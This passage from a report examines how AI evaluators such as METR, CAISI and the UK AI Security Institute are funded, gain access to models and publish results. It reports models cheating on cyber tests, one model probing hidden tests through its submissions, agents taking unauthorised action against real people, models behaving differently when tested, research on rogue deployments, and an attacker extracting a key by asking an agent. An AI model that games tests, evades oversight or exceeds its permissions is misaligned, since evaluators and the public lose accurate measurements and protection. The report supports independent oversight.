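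In the meantime, the money comes from an annual spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular funding. CAISI's $10 million is about 1/8,000 of that. Congress could multiply CAISI's budget by ten with little effect on the total, but it could also cut such a small item with little opposition. CIO Dive noted that proposed cuts to NIST and the departure of key staff had already raised doubts in 2025 about whether the agency could do all its work.

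### Changes at the top

CAISI had two directors and an acting director within about four months in 2026. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

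A change of director doesn't by itself interrupt a series of tests, since the staff who run them can carry on. But someone has to decide which models to test first, argue for the budget and approve results for publication. An acting director who also runs NIST will have limited time for this, and may reasonably leave the bigger decisions to a permanent successor.

The British institute's leaders have changed too. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in the first half of 2026. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had helped set up the institute and build its research, gave up her full-time role at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair, according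 to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute direct access to the top of government. An institute that relies on one person's connections can lose influence when that person leaves. The nonprofits have been steadier in this respect. Jaime Sevilla, one of Epoch's founders, still directs it, and Beth Barnes still works on METR's evaluations.

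### The OECD's two kinds of money

The OECD is the least exposed of the three to a change of government. Its members agree a programme of work and a budget every two years, and all contribute to the core budget under a formula based mainly on the size of their economies. They normally decide by consensus. A single government would therefore have trouble closing the AI observatory. However, the United States is the largest contributor, at roughly a fifth of the core budget, and could do serious damage by leaving or refusing to pay.

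Governments and other donors can also make voluntary contributions, usually for particular projects. These are closer to the nonprofits' project grants, because they come with a purpose and an end date. For example, Germany's labour ministry has paid for an OECD programme on AI, work and skills, and the observatory presents some of its results.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the observatory's costs divide between the core budget and voluntary money. Permanent staff run it, which suggests that the core budget covers most basic upkeep and voluntary money pays for additions. If so, the database of national policies is safer than newer projects such as the capability indicators, which need somebody to organise and pay for each round of expert ratings. The charts that rely on commercial data also need a paid subscription, which a manager looking for savings might find easier to cut than a staff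 post.

The OECD can offer this stability partly because it does little testing. It mostly compiles others' measurements, so it does not need a laboratory or advance access to models, and its findings rarely embarrass a particular company or government. It could not use its budget to continue METR's series or the British institute's unless its members gave it a very different job.

### What changed when "safety" left the names

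Both national institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The AI Safety Institute in London became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. A new name doesn't matter much to a series of test results if the tests stay the same, so the useful comparison is between what each institute measured before and after the change.

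In Britain, ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described the change as a move to "a clearer, more focused remit". But most of the main measurements seem to have continued. In May 2024, under its old name, the institute published results on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards. Its trends report of December 2025 covers the same subjects and adds more on society.

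Its cybersecurity figures cover the periods before and after the renaming. Models completed 9% of the tasks that the institute rates as apprentice-level in late 2023 and 50% by the end of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report also includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The institute's decision to ask about this suggests that it probably hasn't narrowed its work strictly to security.

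The list of posts on the AI Security Institute's blog supports the same conclusion. It includes work from 2026 on whether AI systems flatter their users and whether they admit to being AI, and a series of studies on models that act against their developers' intentions. The blog last used the label "Safety Cases", for structured arguments that a system is safe, on 10 February 2025, just before the renaming. But it published an example of a safety case in May 2025 under the label "Red Team", so that work continued. The list shows no earlier series on bias that could have ended when ministers excluded the subject, though the renaming may have prevented one from starting.

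The American change was sharper in tone. In the Department of Commerce's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", namely cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to investigate foreign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). But MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

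MacKenzie was probably right about the testing. CAISI kept testing models, and cyber and biological risks were on its agenda both before and after the change. The published results changed more. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes released joint evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. CAISI's best-known publication under its new name, in September 2025, was about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2026, it worked with the British institute again, on an assessment that found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

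Those evaluations are useful to people outside government who want to know how far behind Chinese models are. But they can't continue the series that the two 2024 reports might have started, on what the most advanced American models can do before release. CAISI kept collecting that information and renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the new instructions, but much of what it learned stayed inside government.

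By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The committee-approved version of Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The name changes are mostly a nuisance, but outsiders now have to look for one organisation's results under several names.

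### Two years of British tests before a public trend

The British institute began testing in November 2023 and published its first trends report on 18 December 2025. Before then, by its own account, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It had also published the results of May 2024, the two joint evaluations, research papers and a good deal of software, but readers couldn't see the trend from these individual results.

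The delay mattered because the British government already had much of the data. The institute had been testing models on cyber tasks for more than a year when METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. But it had not published a comparable estimate, so anyone trying to judge the pace of progress that spring had nothing from the institute to compare with METR's estimate for software work.

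However, the institute kept its results during the delay, so when it finally published, it could show them going back to 2023. A tracker that never tested a model may not be able to test it later, since developers withdraw old models. A secret series is therefore much better than none if someone eventually releases it, though no rule obliges a British minister to do so.

The government had good reasons to keep some test questions private, since they could be misused and developers might train their models on the answers, even by accident. But a yearly chart of average scores would reveal little about the questions. When the government did publish, its factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) said the purpose was to strengthen transparency, improve public understanding and build trust, all of which would have been just as desirable a year earlier.

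The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions. By 25 November 2026, its blog listed no second edition and its website banner still pointed to the first. The institute could still meet this aim, since "regular" could mean yearly and the first anniversary falls on 18 December.

In the meantime the AI Security Institute has updated some parts of the report separately, and has kept the cyber figures the most current. In a May 2026 post it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every few months, that the doubling had become faster, and that recent models were above its earlier trends. The first edition's doubling time of eight months was out of date within half a year. In July the institute estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through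 most of 2025. Its blog shows no similar update for the chemistry and biology questions.

A second edition will also have to account for changes in method. In 2026 the institute found that models do better when testers let them use more computing during a test, and that the size of this allowance affects how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. After AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, it changed the security of its testing systems, which might affect some scores too. Outsiders can't recompute the institute's results as they can METR's, so readers will have to trust its account of how comparable the new numbers are.

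The institute deserves credit for disclosing that incident, which many government departments would have kept private. It published a description of its failure, then an account of the security changes and an investigation into why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did.

### CAISI goes quiet

By contrast, members of Congress were asking by August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News. It had not resumed by November. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Possible explanations are security concerns, a staff shortage, the lack of a permanent director and political pressure, but there isn't enough public evidence to choose between them.

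Two former officials also told the Associated Press anonymously that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be true, but more money would not help people who follow AI progress from outside if CAISI published nothing.

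CAISI had never published results on a regular schedule, so the public lost less than it would if METR or Epoch stopped publishing. A regular schedule would also have made it harder to stop quietly, because people would have noticed the first missed date.

### What public money can do that donations can't

The best argument for public funding is that some tests need a government's help. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, evaluators may have to compare its answers with classified information, which people without a security clearance can't do. NIST says that CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists work closely with the institute. METR and Epoch could not buy this kind of help with grant money.

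The British institute has about six times as much to spend as METR and Epoch had together in their latest reported years, and it can cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, persuasion and safeguards at the same time. It ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which would be a very large project for a nonprofit of 25 or 30 people. It also has the standing to work with other governments, and in 2026 it made agreements with Germany and Australia.

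Public money doesn't always remove the need for help from developers. The package that gave the institute an extra £120 million also set up a government laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits are for a different body, but they could be worth three times the institute's stated annual budget. METR's dependence on free tokens looks less like a weakness peculiar to nonprofits when even a government accepts free model use on that scale.

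The argument against relying on governments is that they answer first to ministers and voters, and only then to the readers of their charts. This is mostly as it should be. The British institute exists to inform the government, and a confidential warning that leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw may do more good than a public graph. But the institute can do its main job well and still be an unreliable source for everyone else.

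So far the nonprofits have published more regularly than the government bodies, although their funding is less secure. METR and Epoch have updated their main series often, while the British institute has produced one edition of its trends report in three years, plus occasional updates. CAISI has no public series. For anyone who needs new figures every few months, gaps in government publication have been a bigger problem up to now than the risk of nonprofits losing their donors.

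Governments can partly protect each other against this. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share their findings, so one may be able to publish work that the other would have kept back. But both have to consent. The last joint result on the British institute's list is the assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

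## What access do developers give before release, and on what terms?

An unreleased AI model runs only on its developer's computers, so nobody outside can test it without permission. Developers have given METR and the two national institutes *pre-release access* for several years, usually to one model at a time. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The terms, which vary considerably, determine what a tracker can see and how much of it the public may learn.

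### From invitation to publication

A test starts when a developer offers access or agrees to a tracker's request. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explained that it gives outsiders access because they can confirm its safety claims, catch things its own staff have missed and build trust.

If a developer doesn't agree to give access before release, the tracker has to wait until the model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement.

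Two of the 15 evaluations date from 2026. The June evaluation covered GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of three models that OpenAI launched together, and the September evaluation covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The next step is a contract. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for Sol (METR, 2026) and had an unpaid agreement for Opus 5.5 to assess how far AI was speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). Earlier contracts gave METR almost no rights. METR has described its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, under agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also never saw the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, so METR's findings about earlier versions couldn't establish what the released one could do.

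Testers have received better versions since then. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved partway through development) and the final launch candidates. METR also had the final checkpoint of Sol.

Access usually lasts days or weeks. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. METR estimates that a full test takes at least one to two weeks, so it had little time to repeat failed runs. It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR used five tasks instead of the 228 in its time-horizon suite.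 One was a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR did not say how long it had access to Sol.

Evaluators usually get more access than paying customers. OpenAI gave METR the finished version of Sol and another that METR calls "railfree", presumably without the safeguards that make the public model refuse some requests. Evaluators want such a version because when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI also let METR read Sol's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which customers don't normally see in full. It also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its scaffold for coding agents, along with updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written earlier in the year.

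METR most needs information about the company when it reviews a developer's own account of its risks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and other documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview its staff. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the passages cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR still judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

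Good access doesn't guarantee a new data point for a series, however. Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden test contained. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if it counts them as successes, more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided.

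### Who approves the text

Developers read METR's drafts before publication. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report on Sol. METR says the two sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusions or its tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

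Lucas Sato of METR has listed some of what was removed from a 2025 METR report, apparently the one on GPT-5, after OpenAI reviewed it. These *redactions* (removals of non-public information at a developer's request) included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't check this by comparing the two versions, but the items he listed sound like supporting detail.

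The process for Opus 5.5 was closer to joint editing. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared on METR's website and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

Both results came out as the models launched. METR published its report on Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI first offered the model to what it called "trusted partners", according to R&D World. The summary on Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's system card are both dated 22 September. The public therefore could not respond to either result before the launch. The developers knew more in advance and could have acted on it.

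Some evaluators think a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gave several reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and it could cause harm during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test through an API, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR raised a related problem in its report on Sol. If future models show less bad behaviour, they may have become safer or may have learned to hide it, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out which.

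### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a broader kind of access a few months earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied all four companies over the same period, whether or not they were about to release anything. METR wanted to find out whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

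The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time and to those models' raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

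METR wrote the public report from this material, and it came out on 19 May. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them. After they commented, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its text on Sol in June.

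The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves in the report, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies.

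For a long-running series, this procedure works better than tests tied to releases. METR designed it to be repeated regularly, so it could show how internal models change even when a company releases nothing for months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. But if different companies take part each time, a change in the industry-wide result may be due to who took part. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't easily correct for this.

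### Deeper access, more redactions

METR later examined Anthropic alone, and much more closely. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and a lot of other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could say publicly that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

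In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had sounded more reassuring in its September system card for Opus 5.5, where it wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR's view doesn't directly contradict the system card, since its test of Opus 5.5 was not meant to check any specific threshold. Still, someone who had read only the system card would probably not have expected METR's view.

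The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at the company. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic had removed commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

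METR found in that report that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. People outside the companies want to follow figures like this over time, but they cannot fully recompute this one.

### What governments get

CAISI has agreements with five developers. NIST announced the three newest, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. They were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding, according to a government spokesperson in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do and usually can't be enforced in court.

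Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report but is not among CAISI's five developers. Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI but did not take part in METR's report. Even if both trackers published everything, neither would provide comparable results for all six companies.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, for the same reason that METR wanted a "railfree" Sol.

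CAISI has done 40 or more evaluations, an average of about two a month up to May 2026 if most of them came after its first agreements with developers in 2024. METR's whole list since 2023 has 15 entries. CAISI's work has a different purpose, though. NIST said the agreements would support information-sharing, lead to voluntary product improvements and help the government understand what AI can do, but it did not promise to publish results. Because the improvements are voluntary, it seems a developer could hear about a serious problem from CAISI and release the model anyway.

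The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and it has published less about its terms than METR has. It gets some of its access before release, as it did for the joint tests with the American institute in 2024. OpenAI named both institutes among its outside testers in the 2025 survey, and White mentioned the British institute's work on the safety and security of Anthropic's models. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor White said how long the institute gets with a model or whether a developer can ask for changes to its reports.

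The institute's decision not to rank developers in its trends report probably helps it get access, because a company has less to fear from a combined figure than from a result with its name on it. But readers can't tell from the combined trend which developers gave the institute their best models early and which gave it less.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research welcomed the promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might have little effect, because evaluators could still lack the access or resources they needed, or the companies could ignore their findings when making important decisions.

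Anthropic had already tried the idea on a small scale earlier in the year, when a METR researcher, at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee, spent some weeks working at the company with access to internal systems. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

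The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They use Anthropic's equipment and office space, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in categories the two sides defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them. If the categories are broad, that power could matter almost as much as a veto, at least for the evidence behind a finding.

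Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Its examples of sensitive information include details of computing and training. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions. METR's staff may therefore see the true values of numbers that Epoch can only estimate, but they could not pass them on for Epoch's compute series unless Anthropic agreed to disclose them.

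The company has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee. The daily work is similar, but METR lacks the legal powers of the regulators that bank examiners normally represent.

Being inside a company also doesn't make evaluators' results comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Changing the software around a weaker model can even let it outperform a stronger one.

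### Four outside teams at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they can get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

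METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can sample checkpoints from the run, as well as records of what the model did in training and tests and warnings from OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly inform OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

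Apollo Research has the largest commitment whose size has been published. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to work at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

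Apollo is less free to publish what it learns in conversation. It can use something an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects employees from having a casual remark treated as the company's position. It also gives OpenAI a way to keep an awkward fact out of the report, although Apollo may say that the company declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

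Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. The period includes the Christmas holidays, so the team may have less than six weeks of working time. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw chains of thought. OpenAI has also agreed to provide selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out its case that the models are safe.

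OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI turned down. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing, devices and office space. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee if needed.

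Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions. The committee will get the full version, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will know what the public version leaves out. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI has not released. This severely restricts any public series on internal models, because a team working under these terms could test such a model in the same way as its predecessors but could not publish the result until OpenAI released the model.

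These terms fall well short of the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. That assessment seems fair, because six people with four months inside a company can learn things that no ten-day test would reveal, even if they see less than an employee does.

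The shorter projects at OpenAI have fixed terms of six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is also voluntary, so the company could presumably end it, though that would be embarrassing after announcing it so publicly.

### Keeping the access secure

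Access to unreleased models makes a small nonprofit like METR an attractive target, and it must also keep its own staff from giving secrets away. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". For each evaluation, they work from a secret copy of METR's code. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because even a truthful "we don't have access to that model" can reveal something. METR also warns staff that their calendar entries might appear on the screen outside a meeting room.

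These precautions also make mistakes in the measurements harder to catch, because only people working on an evaluation can see the model's output. METR has 25 technical staff, so it doesn't have many people to put on each project.

METR (2026) sorts company data into four classes. The highest includes model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents, which are among the data developers worry about most. The second includes results from private models, hidden reasoning, and the keys to models without their normal safeguards. METR keeps both classes behind internal barriers and gives researchers easier access to the rest.

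Two incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login. An attacker got an API key (the code that gives software access to a model) by asking one of the agents for it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks.

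METR took so long to notice the theft partly because the free credits that make its evaluations affordable came with no bill. It also had no way to set a spending limit on the key, and its staff were used to running huge numbers of tests and seeing strange error messages. METR says that the researcher had no access to sensitive data and that the attacker got nothing beyond the one key.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get into unreleased models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a flaw that could expose unpublished results, including some from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and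 its staff's access to sensitive data.

METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services onto separate infrastructure, shut down old systems and started monitoring its keys for unusual use. It also planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Developers are unlikely to share their best models without such measures, though donors may find them less appealing to fund than a new benchmark.

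When a tracker works on a developer's premises, the most sensitive material need not leave the company. Anthropic supplies METR's equipment for on-site work, and OpenAI provides a secure environment on site. But a tracker also needs to consult old results when it changes its method, as METR did when it rebuilt its time-horizon series in January. It may lose results kept on the developer's machines when the project ends, so any agreement meant to support a series should specify which records the tracker can keep.

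The main arrangements at the start of December 2026 were as follows:

| Tracker | Access | Legal footing | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, tests of single models | Unreleased model, sometimes with raw reasoning, fewer safeguards and company facts; ten business days for Opus 5.5 | Voluntary agreement for each test | Developer reviews the text; OpenAI had to approve the report on Sol |
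| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models and non-public facts from four companies | Voluntary pilot agreements; companies could leave silently | No company approval of the final text; companies could redact non-public facts |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people on site, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Voluntary | No veto; Anthropic can redact within agreed categories, which it interprets |
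| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Voluntary pilot | Subject to OpenAI's protocols on publication and disclosure periods |
| CAISI | Models from five developers before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Voluntary agreements, including memorandums of understanding | No promise to publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 30 systems since 2023, some before release | Voluntary cooperation | Publishes combined trends without ranking developers, and some separate results |
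| Epoch AI, AI Index, OECD | Mostly released models and public information | Usually no special agreement with developers | Decide for themselves, within data suppliers' licences |

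## What is lost when access narrows or ends?

If developers ended all of these arrangements, most of the best-known series would continue. METR publishes time horizons for public models, and its policy is to release an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs benchmark scores, which Epoch can obtain as an ordinary customer. The OECD can count policies and incidents without running a model. Epoch could also keep estimating training compute, although its estimates become less precise as developers disclose less.

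Evaluators would have to stop studying things customers never see. METR could not repeat its Frontier Risk Report or measure how much AI speeds up research inside a company, and CAISI could not test models before release. Some tests of dangerous skills could continue, since anyone can give a public model a hacking task, but the model's safeguards may make it refuse.

Gaps can also spread from one tracker to another. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, so a model that METR can't test is missing from both places.

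### How far public models trail internal ones

Developers have a model before they sell it, so the horizon of the best public model tells outsiders roughly where internal models stood some time ago. If internal models lead by L months and horizons double every D months, then

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(L/D)

Suppose the lead is six months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in their November update. Their figure for the public model's horizon is 27 hours, so the internal model's horizon would be 27 × 2^(6/3.6), or about 86 hours. That is more than two 40-hour weeks of skilled work, compared with about three and a half working days for the public model.

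Nobody has measured the 86-hour horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time was robust to within 10%, and changing it by that much would put the horizon between about 77 and 97 hours. The horizons themselves are much less certain than the doubling time. If METR's human times are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and the internal model's could be anywhere from 37 to 197 hours. The public model's horizon would change by the same factor, so the internal model's would still be about three times as long.

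The six-month lead is the weakest input because it is only an assumption. Claude Mythos Preview offers one test of it. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. It launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use about two months later, on 9 June. A two-month lead would imply a horizon of about 40 hours in the calculation above, but the real lead was longer because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but concluded that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

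METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, a month before Fable 5 came out. A withheld model can therefore still appear on a public chart if the developer announces it and lets a tracker test it. However, METR labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable in the same update, so it needed harder tasks as well as access.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. Customers waited only two to six weeks longer for a new model, but a data series that covers only public models will probably never include GPT-6.1.

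Other evidence suggests shorter leads for some models. In November, METR published a chart of public and internal Anthropic models on a capability scale. The forum writer dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models shared dates with public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the chart's trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, which would imply a horizon of about 31 hours. The writer thought that each pair were versions of the same underlying model, and that another internal model, which scored much higher, belonged to the Mythos class. The chart may therefore show a large lead as well as two small ones.

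*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pointed out that within about a week of GPT-6.2's release, a newer internal OpenAI model was already ahead of it on one measure of training progress. These cases suggest that internal models lead released ones by a few weeks to several months. A six-month lead is plausible for a particular skill or an unusually cautious release, but it is probably too long to assume for all leading models.

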